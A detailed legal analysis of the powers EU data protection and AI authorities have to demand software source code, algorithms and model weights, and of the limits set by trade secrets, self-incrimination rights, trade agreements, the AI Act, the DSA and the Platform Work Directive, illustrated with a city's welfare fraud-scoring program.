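The EU's main law on trade secrets is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016). It defines a trade secret as information that people in the trade do not generally know or have easy access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. The source code of a commercial program usually meets all three conditions.

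The Trade Secrets Directive protects companies against people who unlawfully obtain, use or disclose their secrets. Under Article 1(2)(b), it does not affect rules that require companies to disclose trade secrets to public authorities so that they can do their work. Article 58(1) of the GDPR is such a rule if it covers source code. A company therefore gains little by showing that its code is secret. It has to argue that the authority's powers don't extend to code, or that the authority doesn't need the code for the investigation.

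Under Article 3(2), disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. The licence held by the city with the fraud-scoring program may forbid it to show the code to anybody. But if the authority orders the city to hand over any code it holds, the supplier could hardly claim that the city disclosed a secret unlawfully. The supplier might still sue for breach of contract, but a court is unlikely to enforce a confidentiality clause that conflicts with a legal duty.

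The directive also allows some evidence to be obtained without an order. The city may study and test a copy of the program that it lawfully holds, unless a valid duty, such as a licence term, prevents this. If one of the supplier's engineers reveals unlawful code to protect the public interest, Article 5(b) requires courts to dismiss a trade secret claim against that engineer.

Article 54(2) of the GDPR imposes a duty of professional secrecy on an authority's members and staff, which covers the trade secrets a company discloses to them and continues after they leave. The article does not mention outside experts, so an authority that hires one to read code should impose the same duty by contract if national law doesn't already do so.

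A company may worry less that officials will leak its code than that hackers will break into the authority's systems. This concern is reasonable, but it affects where the authority reads the code more than whether it may read it. The reviewer could, for example, use a computer without an internet connection.

### What the complainant can see

A complainant has a much weaker claim to the code, as the credit-scoring case C-203/22 shows. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet objected that the logic was a trade secret. The information it did give her suggested that her credit standing was very good, which contradicted the assessment.

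An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula and the value the company had assigned her for each factor. To let her check these, the company would also have to list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. A complex formula does not meet this requirement, because most people can't understand it. It may be enough to tell somebody how different data would have changed the result. For example, the city could tell a benefit recipient that her score was 83, that it would have been 71 if she had not moved house in March, and that payments stop above 80.

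If a company believes that even such an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret, because a member state can't decide the result of this weighing in advance.

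Trade secrecy can therefore limit what the complainant sees, but not what the authority sees when it weighs the competing interests. This also helps with accuracy, because the authority can use a paired test to check whether the figure of 71 is correct, something the recipient can't do.

According to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*, the ruling is likely to raise further questions about when and how companies should consult the authority, and to increase the burden on authorities.

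### The right not to incriminate oneself

A company might also refuse to hand over its source code because the code would prove that it broke the law. EU law gives people more protection against self-incrimination than it gives companies.

The leading case on individuals' right to silence is the CJEU's *Consob* (C-481/19, 2021). Consob, the Italian financial regulator, had fined a man a total of €300,000 for insider dealing. It fined him another €50,000 because he repeatedly asked to postpone his hearing and then declined to answer questions. The Court held that a regulator may not penalise a person for withholding answers that could establish their liability for an offence punishable by penalties of a criminal nature. The right covers questions of fact as well as confessions, but it does not excuse a refusal to appear or delaying tactics.

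Companies have had a narrower right since *Orkem*, a 1989 competition case. The European Commission can compel a company to state the facts it knows and hand over existing documents, even if these prove a violation, but it can't compel answers that amount to admitting one. In *Consob*, the CJEU kept this rule for companies and refused to apply it to people.

These protections depend on whether a penalty is criminal in nature, whatever national law calls it. Siclari and Tosza report in *Gathering of Electronic Evidence in Punitive Administrative Proceedings in the EU* that the European Court of Human Rights treated an Italian competition fine of €6 million as criminal, notably because of its severity. GDPR fines can be much higher, so at least the larger ones would probably count as criminal too. The *Orkem* rule comes from competition law, but a data protection authority would be wise to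 follow it.

Source code is an existing document. The company wrote it to run a product, not to answer an investigator, and the same is true of its version history, logs and internal e-mails. A written explanation of the code is different, because the company produces it at the authority's request. Whether the company must provide one depends on the question:

| What the authority asks the company | Likely position |
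| --- | --- |
| Hand over the code that ran on 3 March | It must, even if the code proves the violation. |
| Describe what the program does when a score exceeds the limit | It must, because this is a question of fact. |
| List every payment that stopped before a caseworker opened the file | It probably must, although the list may prove most of the case. |
| Confirm that the program made decisions that Article 22 prohibits | It can refuse, because the answer would admit the violation. |

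The authority loses little by leaving out the last question, since it can draw the legal conclusion itself. It should also be careful with questions about motives. In *Orkem* the Court struck down questions about what the company had intended to achieve, so a demand to explain why the developers left out human review might go too far. The authority can get the same information from old design documents without this difficulty.

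A company that won't say whether anybody reviewed the suspensions may still lose the case under the accountability principle. If it faces a large fine, it could argue that this violates the presumption of innocence. The argument has some force if the authority has no other evidence, but much less if the logs also suggest that nobody reviewed the suspensions.

A freelance developer, or a doctor who runs a practice alone, has the wider right to silence that *Consob* gives to individuals. They could probably refuse to explain a program if the explanation might lead to a heavy fine, but whether they could also withhold the code is less certain. If an engineer works for a company, a GDPR fine usually falls on the company, but the engineer could still stay silent if the answers might support a criminal charge.

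### Professional secrecy

Any restriction that a member state adopts under Article 90 of the GDPR to protect professional secrecy must be necessary and proportionate. It can cover only personal data that the organisation obtained through work covered by the duty of secrecy. A law firm could therefore use such a rule to protect a client's file, but not the program that sorts its files.

Germany has made extensive use of this option. Under section 29(3) of its Federal Data Protection Act, authorities have no right of access to the data or premises of doctors, lawyers and similar professions if access would breach their duty of secrecy. The same applies to their processors, so a company that hosts software for medical practices may be able to refuse inspectors access to a server that holds patient records. The authority could avoid much of this restriction by reading the code on a computer that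 holds no patient data and testing the program with invented patient records.

### Premises and proportionality

The European Court of Human Rights extended the protection of the home to company offices in 2002, in *Société Colas Est v. France*. French officials investigating a suspected cartel had entered construction companies' offices and taken documents without a judge's authorisation. The ruling helps a company challenge how inspectors entered its offices, but is less useful for challenging their review of its source code, because the authority can also demand the code by letter.

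Inspectors have to stick to the subject of their visit. In 2015 the Court of Justice annulled two inspection decisions against Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, because the European Commission had told its officials before an earlier search about a second suspicion that the order for that search did not mention. That was also a competition case, but courts will probably apply similar limits to data protection inspectors.

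A company's best argument for narrowing a demand for code is proportionality, which Recital 129 of the GDPR requires of every measure an authority takes. Suppose an authority wants to know whether a program deletes old records and asks for the entire two-million-line repository. The company could reasonably offer just the deletion routine, the code that calls it and an hour with the engineer who maintains it.

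The authority shouldn't accept a company's own selection of source code files if it can't tell what the company has left out. In the Street View case, Google chose the files that its outside reviewers received. A sensible compromise might be to let the reviewer search the whole repository at the company's offices and copy only the relevant files.

### Who can read the authority's file

Once an authority has a company's source code, the company may worry about who else can obtain it. The accused party can normally see the evidence against it so that it can defend itself. This can be a problem if, for example, the authority is investigating a city and got the code from the city's software supplier. The authority may then have to show the city enough of the code to support its findings and black out the rest.

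The Court of Justice gave complainants a right to some of the file on 5 November 2026, in case C-205/25. *Bavaria's data watchdog faces November 5 EU ruling on access requests* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the dispute began. Joachim Lindenberg, a journalist who blogs about data protection, complained to the Bavarian authority about a third party in May 2022. In October the authority told him that it had found violations and that a warning would follow if they continued. He asked for details of the measures it had taken and, when he got no answer, for all the data it held about him.

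The authority refused, citing a Bavarian law that rules out any right to access or inspect its files. Lindenberg sued. In 2024 the authority gave him electronic access to the file but did not accept that it was required to, and he continued the case to have the refusal declared unlawful.

Pfitzer (2026) reports in *Auskunft auch von der Aufsicht* that Lindenberg won on both questions before the Court. An authority that handles a complaint is itself a controller of the complainant's data and must in principle give the complainant access to that data. The Bavarian law breaches the GDPR because it excludes this access completely.

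The authority had argued that the GDPR strictly separates authorities from controllers. The Court answered that this is normally true, but an authority can still be both. Albrecht (2026), in *EuGH*, quotes the Court's main concern that complainants would otherwise have no GDPR rights against the authority, including the right to have their data corrected. The GDPR would also not require the authority to keep the data secure.

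The Court also rejected the reasons that the authority gave for the blanket rule:

- To protect other people, the authority can black out their data instead of refusing everything.
- It was not clear how giving complainants their data could threaten the authority's independence. If the requests cause too much work, the member state has to provide enough staff and money.
- Public security would justify a restriction only if there were a real and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and nothing in the case suggested one.

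The Court had made the same objection to blanket rules when it considered the Austrian law on business secrets. However, the judgment gives complainants a right only to their own data, not to the whole file. According to Pfitzer, it does not expressly settle which parts of a company's submissions a complainant can see, and how authorities will weigh business secrets in practice remains open. He expects that what a company tells the authority about the complainant, such as details of their orders or behaviour, will usually count as the complainant's data.

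In the city's case, the recipient could probably obtain her score, the inputs behind it and the log entry recording the suspension of her payment. This right would not cover the source code, which contains nothing about her. A company should submit customer records and technical secrets separately, because combining them in one document makes the authority's job harder and exposes the company to unnecessary risk.

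Judges may also read the code if the company appeals. The directive on trade secrets requires member states to let courts restrict access to documents and hearings, and remove secret passages from published judgments. But this requirement applies only to lawsuits about the unlawful acquisition, use or disclosure of a trade secret. A company appealing a GDPR fine has to rely on national rules of procedure for similar protection.

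### BOSCO: code for everybody

In Spain, the private foundation Civio has won access to a government program's source code under freedom of information law. Electricity suppliers use the program, BOSCO, to check whether applicants qualify for the *bono social*, a discount for vulnerable consumers. Civio asked for the code in 2018. In February 2019 Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results, but not the code.

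Two courts upheld the refusal before the Tribunal Supremo (Supreme Court) overturned their decisions in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (2025), which sets out their reasons. The two courts held that copyright protects the state's software just as it protects a company's. They also relied on a report in which a government IT official warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses. They might then reach data on applicants' income, disabilities or experience of gender violence, and perhaps the connected databases of the tax and social security agencies.

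The court that heard the first appeal added that the program was only a tool, and that people could still challenge the resulting decision in court. This argument seems unconvincing when the program has a hidden error, because a rejected applicant may not know what to challenge.

On 11 September 2025 the Tribunal Supremo weighed these interests again and ruled that Civio should get the code. Civio (2025) reports that the court regarded access to public information as a constitutional right that neither security nor intellectual property can limit absolutely.

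The ruling concerned a public request, not an investigation by a data protection authority, but it still makes it harder for a Spanish public body to refuse such an authority its code. If the body may have to give the code to a foundation that can publish it, it can hardly justify withholding it from officials who must keep it secret.

The ruling may not help much with a program like the city's. The Spanish state owned BOSCO, whereas the city only has a licence and may not hold the code. A private supplier could also lose sales if competitors read its code, so a court might weigh the interests differently. Civio waited about seven years to win, which is too long for most complaints about a stopped payment.

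### Trade agreements

Several EU trade agreements prohibit governments from demanding source code, mainly to stop them from forcing foreign companies to give up their technology. Under Article 207 of the Trade and Cooperation Agreement with the United Kingdom, a party "shall not require the transfer of, or access to, the source code of software" that a person of the other party owns. Article 8.73 of the Economic Partnership Agreement with Japan likewise provides that a party "may not require" transfer or access.

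Neither article is limited to conditions for entering a market. Read literally, they would cover an order from a data protection authority to a British or Japanese company. Both contain exceptions for particular public bodies:

| Agreement | Who can still require source code |
| --- | --- |
| EU–UK | Courts and administrative tribunals; competition authorities; regulators applying laws on "public safety with regard to users online", with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure |
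| EU–Japan | Courts, administrative tribunals and competition authorities remedying a violation of competition law; courts and authorities protecting intellectual property |

Neither list includes data protection authorities. The British exception for online safety might cover an app that exposes children to strangers, but it would be hard to argue that it covers a welfare score.

An authority would therefore have to rely on the general exceptions in each agreement. These allow measures necessary to enforce laws protecting people's privacy when others process their data, as long as the measures do not discriminate arbitrarily or serve as a disguised barrier to trade. In the EU–UK agreement, Article 199 applies the exceptions to all the rules on digital trade. A company might argue that they cover only certification, because the agreement's source code article mentions them only in that context,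 but Article 199 makes that argument weak.

These clauses are unlikely to stop an investigation. Under both agreements, companies cannot rely on the clauses directly in EU courts, so the British or Japanese government would have to take up a company's complaint. The clauses protect only software owned by a British or Japanese person, which excludes most American suppliers. They also cover only source code, so an authority can still ask for logs, run tests and probably demand a learned model's parameters.

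A later EU agreement with New Zealand, which took effect in May 2024, contains a broader exception. The exception expressly preserves regulators' access to source code for investigations and inspections, including checks for discrimination and bias, if the regulators protect the code against unauthorised disclosure.

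## Newer EU laws that name algorithms or source code

Since 2022 the EU has adopted several laws that are more specific than the GDPR about access to software. The AI Act lets some authorities demand source code, the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission demand access to algorithms, and the Platform Work Directive regulates software that manages workers. These laws can help a data protection authority get evidence that is hard to obtain under the GDPR. But companies can now also argue that the GDPR does not let authorities demand source code, because legislators mentioned it in the AI Act and may have left it out of the GDPR on purpose.

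### The AI Act: source code as a last resort

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates AI systems largely as products. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to grant, reduce or revoke welfare benefits. The city's fraud-scoring program would probably be high-risk if it uses a learned model. A program that only applies rules written by people, such as ten points for a change of address, generally falls outside the Act.

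Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. The Act applies whether or not the provider processes personal data, so it also covers a vendor that only delivers a copy of its program.

A market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products against EU rules, enforces these duties. The European Commission's *Article 74* reproduces the text in force since July 2026. Providers must give this authority full access to their documentation and to the data they used to train, validate and test the system, as far as its tasks require. Source code has a paragraph of its own, Article 74(13), with stricter conditions:

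- The authority must make a reasoned request.
- It must need the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which cover matters such as data quality, logging, human oversight and accuracy.
- It must have exhausted tests, audits and checks of the provider's data and documentation, or these must have proved insufficient.

Suppose the market surveillance authority wants to know whether a caseworker can stop a suspension in the city's program. It would first read the manual and test the program with invented recipients. If the program always waited for a caseworker in the tests, but the city's logs showed suspensions that no caseworker approved, the authority would have good reason to ask for the code. The words "or proved insufficient" suggest that the authority can stop testing once its tests have failed to answer the question, even if the provider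 argues that other tests are still possible.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July 2026. It left Article 74 unchanged but postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as welfare and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until the requirements apply to the city's program, a market surveillance authority would hardly need its code to check compliance with them.

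The wait could be even longer because the amending articles, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), generally exempt systems already on the market when the requirements start to apply, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Until then, an investigator who wants to read the code of the city's existing program will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

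### When the data protection authority supervises AI too

Each member state chooses its market surveillance authorities, but Article 74(8) limits the choice for some sensitive uses. For high-risk AI, including biometric systems, used in law enforcement, migration and border control, justice and democratic processes, the state must appoint either its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence. The European Data Protection Supervisor has this role for the EU's own institutions, except the Court of Justice when it acts as a court.

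Welfare is not on this list, so the authority that investigates the city under the GDPR may never have the AI Act's power to access source code. For banks, the financial regulator has that power by default.

The new role could matter most in police cases like the one about BriefCam. A data protection authority that is also the market surveillance authority could ask the manufacturer for the documentation and, if necessary, the code, instead of relying on the police and their ministry. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, whom the authority can contact.

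An authority that enforces both the AI Act and the GDPR should be clear about which law it is using. The AI Act protects the confidentiality of what a market surveillance authority obtains, but Article 74 doesn't settle whether the same officials can then use a provider's code to fine one of the provider's customers under the GDPR. A separate request for the code under the GDPR would avoid a dispute over this.

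### Documents and tests through another authority

A data protection authority without this second role can still use Article 77 of the AI Act. This article gives bodies that protect fundamental rights access to information and documentation created or kept under the Act, if they need it for their work. Data protection authorities are among these bodies because data protection is a fundamental right under the EU Charter.

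Before the 2026 amendments, these bodies could request the documentation themselves and only had to inform the market surveillance authority. Now, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 77* shows, they request it from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the provider or deployer (the organisation using the system) where necessary. The amendments also removed a restriction to certain high-risk uses.

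In the city's case, this could produce a useful explanation of the score, because the technical documentation of a high-risk system must describe the general logic of its algorithms and the relevance of its parameters. It is doubtful whether the article also covers source code, since a company writes code to make its product work rather than to comply with the AI Act.

If the documents don't show whether somebody has violated fundamental rights, the data protection authority can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk system. The market surveillance authority must do so within a reasonable time and closely involve the data protection authority. For an authority with few technical staff, such a test may be more useful than a right to see the source code.

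Data protection authorities worried that the new procedure would put another authority in charge of their requests. According to the summary of the European Data Protection Board's *114th Plenary meeting*, the Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor wanted market surveillance authorities to act only as administrative contact points. Abreu Advogados, a Portuguese law firm, adds that the two bodies didn't want market surveillance authorities to assess whether a request was necessary or proportionate. The final text doesn't specify who assesses this, but Recital 36 of the amending regulation confirms that data protection authorities keep any power they have to request information from companies directly. They can therefore bypass the new procedure if their GDPR powers already cover what they want.

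### General-purpose models

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it may evaluate a model either to assess compliance, if the information it has requested is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may then request access to the model through technical means "including source code", and must give its reasons.

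*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that this access can include the source code, the model's weights (its learned parameters) and the servers that run the model, up to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The European Commission can also make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluation, which makes it harder for the provider to recognise the tests and adapt the model to them.

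The list mentions weights separately from source code, which suggests that the Commission regards the two as different. Article 74 mentions only documentation, data sets and code, so a national authority that wants the weights of a high-risk system may have to argue about which of these categories they belong to.

Data protection authorities have no such power under Article 92, and they can't simply use the results. The 2026 amendments also made the AI Office the only authority that enforces the AI Act for many systems built on a provider's own general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms. Information it collects with its new powers over those systems may be used only for the purposes of the AI Act. A data protection authority investigating one of those systems under the GDPR would have to request the information itself.

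### The Digital Services Act: access to algorithms

The Digital Services Act (DSA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, regulates online intermediaries. It gives the Commission special powers over very large platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 69, the Commission's inspectors can enter a company's premises and require it to give access to and explain its IT system, algorithms and data handling. Article 72 lets the Commission order a company to give access to its databases and algorithms and explain them, without a visit.

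Neither article contains the words "source code", so a company might offer only a written description of its algorithm. But Article 72 mentions explanations separately, so "access" should mean more than a description. What a platform would hand over is also unclear. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) discuss researchers' access to data under the DSA and point out that the algorithms in such platforms change constantly and are difficult to locate. The Commission faces the same problem.

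Unlike a market surveillance authority under the AI Act, the Commission doesn't have to try other methods first. It can also order a company to keep documents, a power that Article 58(1) of the GDPR doesn't mention. In January 2025 the Commission asked X for internal documents about its recommender system, which chooses the posts that users see. It also ordered X to preserve documents on future changes to its algorithms and requested access to some of X's technical interfaces.

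A recommender system can also be a data protection problem. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR*, adopted in final form on 17 September 2026, do not rule out that showing someone particular content may be a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably if it can have serious consequences for that person. The Commission and a data protection authority could then investigate the same algorithm.

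The guidelines rely on the principle of sincere cooperation, under which EU and national bodies must assist each other. If an authority has to examine whether a company complies with a law that another authority enforces, the two should consult each other. This applies even if a member state hasn't given its data protection authority any formal role under the DSA. In 2023, the Court of Justice similarly required the German competition authority to consult data protection authorities before assessing Meta's compliance with the GDPR.

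Consultation also reduces the risk of contradictory findings and of punishing a company twice for the same conduct. The public authorities that commented on the draft wanted practical cooperation and no conflicting enforcement, according to the Board's consultation report (EDPB, 2026).

A data protection authority that is consulted does not necessarily receive the Commission's evidence, though, and the guidelines can't bind the Commission. The authority may get more direct access to the algorithm if the Commission appoints one of the authority's experts to help with monitoring, which Article 72 allows if the authority agrees.

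### The Platform Work Directive: GDPR powers over algorithmic management

The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers people who work through apps such as Uber and Glovo. *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article about its implementation in Germany, puts their number at more than 28 million, based on figures from EU institutions. Article 24 makes data protection authorities responsible for enforcing the directive's main rules on algorithmic management, where those rules concern data protection. The authorities use their GDPR powers and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

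Several of these rules address problems that came up in the Glovo and Uber investigations:

- Article 7 prohibits platforms from collecting personal data while someone is neither working nor offering to work.
- Article 9 requires platforms to tell workers, and authorities on request, which main parameters an automated system uses and how important each one is.
- Article 10 requires a human to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account.
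- Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation and a human review.

The rule on suspensions would make an investigation much easier. Article 10 sets no minimum length for a suspension, so a platform couldn't argue that a short one was too minor to count, as it can under Article 22 of the GDPR. The authority would only have to establish who made the decision.

Unlike the GDPR, a directive needs national laws to put it into effect. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt them, according to Ius Laboris' *EU Platform Work Directive* (2026), which surveys their progress. CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reported before the deadline that Hungary had not yet taken any steps, and Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive* described uncertainty about how governments would implement the rules.

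The delay matters because a directive can't impose duties on a private company by itself. If a member state misses the deadline, the European Commission can take it to court. In the meantime, the state's data protection authority can't fine a platform for breaking Article 10, although it can still use the GDPR, as the Italian authority did against Glovo's subsidiary.

### The powers side by side

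| Law | Who holds the power | What it covers | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 58(1) | Data protection authority | "All information", personal data, premises and equipment | Necessary for its tasks |
| AI Act, Article 74(12) | Market surveillance authority | Documentation and data sets of high-risk AI | Relevant and necessary for its tasks |
| AI Act, Article 74(13) | Market surveillance authority | Source code of high-risk AI | Reasoned request; necessary to assess conformity; other checks exhausted or insufficient |
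| AI Act, Article 77 | Bodies protecting fundamental rights | Documentation under the Act; tests of high-risk AI | Necessary for their mandate; request goes through the market surveillance authority |
| AI Act, Article 92 | European Commission | General-purpose models, including source code | Earlier information insufficient, or an investigation of systemic risk |
| DSA, Articles 69 and 72 | European Commission | Databases and algorithms of the largest platforms | Necessary for supervision under the DSA |
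| Platform Work Directive, Article 24 | Data protection authority | Algorithmic management of platform workers | As under the GDPR, once national law applies |

### Does naming source code elsewhere narrow the GDPR?

A company that receives a demand for its source code under the GDPR could point to Article 74(13) of the AI Act, where legislators explicitly gave authorities access to source code, but only as a last resort. Article 58(1) of the GDPR doesn't mention source code or set such conditions. The company could argue that Article 58(1) therefore doesn't cover source code, or covers it only under conditions at least as strict as those in the AI Act. Otherwise, an authority could avoid the AI Act's safeguards by citing the GDPR instead.

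The 2026 amendments give this argument some support. The AI Office has both general powers from the EU's rules on product checks and specific powers with their own limits. According to Recital 33 of the amending regulation, the Office may not get around those limits by relying on a related general power. A company could ask a court to apply the same principle to a data protection authority, especially one that is also the market surveillance authority for the system.

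The arguments that the AI Act leaves the GDPR's power intact seem stronger. Article 2(7) says the Act does not affect the GDPR, with exceptions for correcting bias and for testing new systems under supervision, but none for investigations. Recital 36 preserves direct requests for information under other laws. Recital 33 concerns only the AI Office's powers to enforce the AI Act, and it suggests that legislators say so explicitly when they want to stop an authority from using a general power instead.

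Lawyers normally expect a later, more specific law to prevail over an earlier one. Wünschelbaum explains in *Without Prejudice to What?* that clauses like Article 2(7) prevent this but leave open how the two laws work together. His essay is mainly about when companies may process data, but the clause does not treat investigations differently.

The order in which the EU adopted these laws also weakens the company's case. The GDPR dates from 2016, so the wording of a 2024 law is poor evidence of what legislators meant in the GDPR. In October 2024, four months after adopting the AI Act, the EU made data protection authorities responsible for algorithmic management at work and gave them the GDPR's existing powers for this. That choice would have been strange if legislators thought those powers did not cover software.

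The company's reading would also have odd results. The AI Act doesn't cover most programs that only follow written rules. If Article 74(13) restricted the GDPR for high-risk AI, a data protection authority could obtain the code of a simple benefits calculator more easily than that of a system the EU considers dangerous enough to regulate separately. If the GDPR didn't cover code at all, perhaps no authority could demand the calculator's code from the city.

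No court appears to have decided the question. Even if the GDPR's power is as broad as before, judges may look to the AI Act when they decide whether a particular demand is proportionate. Wünschelbaum describes how other laws can influence the GDPR's open terms, and "necessary" is such a term. A judge could reasonably take Article 74(13) as a model and expect an authority to read the documents and test the system before asking for the code.

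Following this order where possible is sensible, but the GDPR doesn't require it. If a company replaces its software every week and keeps no old versions, the authority should secure a copy of the code at the start, because that code may be gone by the time testing is finished.

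## What authorities order, and whether they have the staff to check

A finding that the city's fraud-scoring program breaks the GDPR doesn't change the program. For that, the authority has to use its corrective powers under Article 58(2), and it can combine several of them in one decision. These are the most relevant to software:

| Measure | What it could mean for the city | Does the program have to change? |
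| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Before the launch, the authority tells the city that the planned scoring would probably break the GDPR | No |
| Reprimand | The authority formally states that the city broke the GDPR | No |
| Order to comply | A caseworker must decide before any payment stops, starting by a set date | Yes |
| Limit or ban | The city must stop using the score, temporarily or permanently | Yes, if the city wants to resume |
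| Order to erase | The city must delete records it should not hold | Sometimes |
| Fine | The city pays, if national law allows fines against it | No |

An order to comply is the most precise of these, because the authority can specify both the manner and the deadline. It should usually describe a result, such as "No payment stops before a caseworker has decided", and leave the code to the engineers. An inspector can also test such a result later. Ignoring any of these orders can lead to a fine up to the GDPR's higher limit.

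Reprimands are very common. William Fry's *A record breaking year* covers the fifteen final decisions that the Irish Data Protection Commission summarised for 2025. The Commission issued a reprimand in every case where it found a violation, except the one against TikTok, and it often added an order. For example, it reprimanded Microsoft for deleting a person's OneDrive files without clearly telling them that it had closed their account, and ordered the company to explain when it deletes such data and how users can appeal. Complying with that order mostly means rewriting policies.

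Other decisions deal with the software more directly. According to the EDPB's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Austrian authority ordered the removal of cookies that Microsoft's software for schools did not technically need. The Croatian authority fined a bank €1.5 million over an app that scanned customers' phones and sent the bank a list of every app installed on them. The Board's summary does not mention an order to remove the scanning function, though the bank could hardly keep it after such a finding.

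### Checking that something changed

The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes how the Commission checked compliance with two of its orders. It had temporarily banned Sligo County Council from using surveillance cameras at several locations. In June 2025 inspectors met council officials and visited camera sites and control rooms, where they found new signs and better security. Maynooth University, which had suffered a breach of staff e-mail accounts, sent a written report on measures such as multi-factor authentication. The Commission analysed the measures and accepted that the university had complied. The annual report does not mention a visit to the university.

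A sign on a wall is easier to check than a program. To check the new version of the city's program, the authority could repeat the test that exposed the problem, then read a few months of logs to see whether any payment still stopped before a caseworker acted.

A court can also suspend an order before there is any compliance to check. In April 2025 the Commission fined TikTok €530 million because staff in China could access European users' data remotely. It also ordered the company to comply within six months or stop the transfers. TikTok told the Irish High Court that this would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. In November the court suspended both orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told users more about the transfers. The Supreme Court agreed in December to hear the Commission's challenge to the suspension.

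Earlier orders about children's data on TikTok and Instagram stayed in force while the companies appealed. Mondaq's *DPC publishes annual report for 2024* notes that the platforms now set children's data to private by default. So an order can change a product years before the dispute over the fine ends.

### Deleting or retraining a model

The GDPR doesn't mention orders to delete a learned model, but an authority could base such an order on its general powers. If personal data remain in the model's parameters, the authority can order their erasure. In March 2024 the Court of Justice held (C-46/23) that an authority may order the erasure of unlawfully processed data even if nobody has requested it. The case concerned personal data that a Hungarian municipality had collected to check who qualified for financial aid.

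According to the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024, an authority may order the erasure of the whole training dataset, or of the model itself, if it is not possible to erase only the unlawful part of the data. The order must be proportionate.

An anonymous model contains no personal data to erase, but the authority could still forbid the city from entering its recipients' data into the model, which would make the model useless to the city. The supplier could keep selling the same model elsewhere.

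No published GDPR decision appears to have ordered a company to delete or retrain a learned model. In the nearest Irish case, the Data Protection Commission went to the High Court in August 2024 over X's use of public posts to train its chatbot, Grok. X agreed to stop using European users' posts from a period of about three months, and the case ended when it made that commitment permanent. The agreement did not cover versions of Grok that X had already trained. The Commission opened a formal inquiry into the training in April 2025.

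The United States has gone further under consumer protection law. Under a 2021 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. A European authority could cite this as evidence that such an order is workable, but not as a precedent.

Whether deletion is proportionate would depend heavily on the model. Suppose 1% of the training records were unlawful. The supplier of a small scoring model could remove them and retrain it in an afternoon, so ordering this would be reasonable. For a large language model, retraining can cost many millions of euros. The company might instead offer "machine unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of certain records. The authority could try membership inference attacks on those records, but a failed attack would not prove that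 their influence was gone. Unlawful data is much easier to deal with before training starts.

### Supervision by consultation

Supervision staff at Ireland's Data Protection Commission often discuss planned products with companies and recommend changes, outside any formal inquiry. The Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers this work from 2021 to 2025 and describes it as voluntary.

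Over those five years, the Commission dealt with companies about some 180 AI products and services. When it announced the report, it named Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok among those companies and said most of the engagements had led to recommendations (Data Protection Commission (2026)). The announcement gives no total for products that companies changed, delayed or dropped. The work is growing. A deputy commissioner said in May that AI made up 25% of the authority's engagement with controllers, and generative AI 79% of that, according to Linkomies, in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*.

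The main issues were transparency and whether companies could rely on their "legitimate interests" as a legal basis for AI training. Woollacott (2026) writes in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of supervision "decisions" involved transparency. These were presumably recommendations, since this team doesn't issue formal decisions. Some companies had kept quiet about their AI for reasons they considered legitimate, such as the risk that fraudsters who understood a system could evade it. The city might say the same about its program. The Commission tells companies that information supplied afterwards can't replace the information they must give people before the processing starts.

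The annual report for 2025 describes what several companies changed:

- Meta paused its plan to train a language model on public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024, at the Commission's request. It submitted new documents in February 2025, eight months later. The changes included an easier objection form, a longer notice period and filters on the data.
- LinkedIn reduced the amount of personal data it would use for training and the period from which the data came. It also improved the measures to exclude users under 18 and to filter out sensitive material such as trade union content.
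- OpenAI rewrote the information for users of ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The Commission had asked for a demonstration of the system's back end to see the safeguards that OpenAI had described.
- Etsy added a link to its customer service chatbot and stated in its privacy policy how long it keeps the transcripts.

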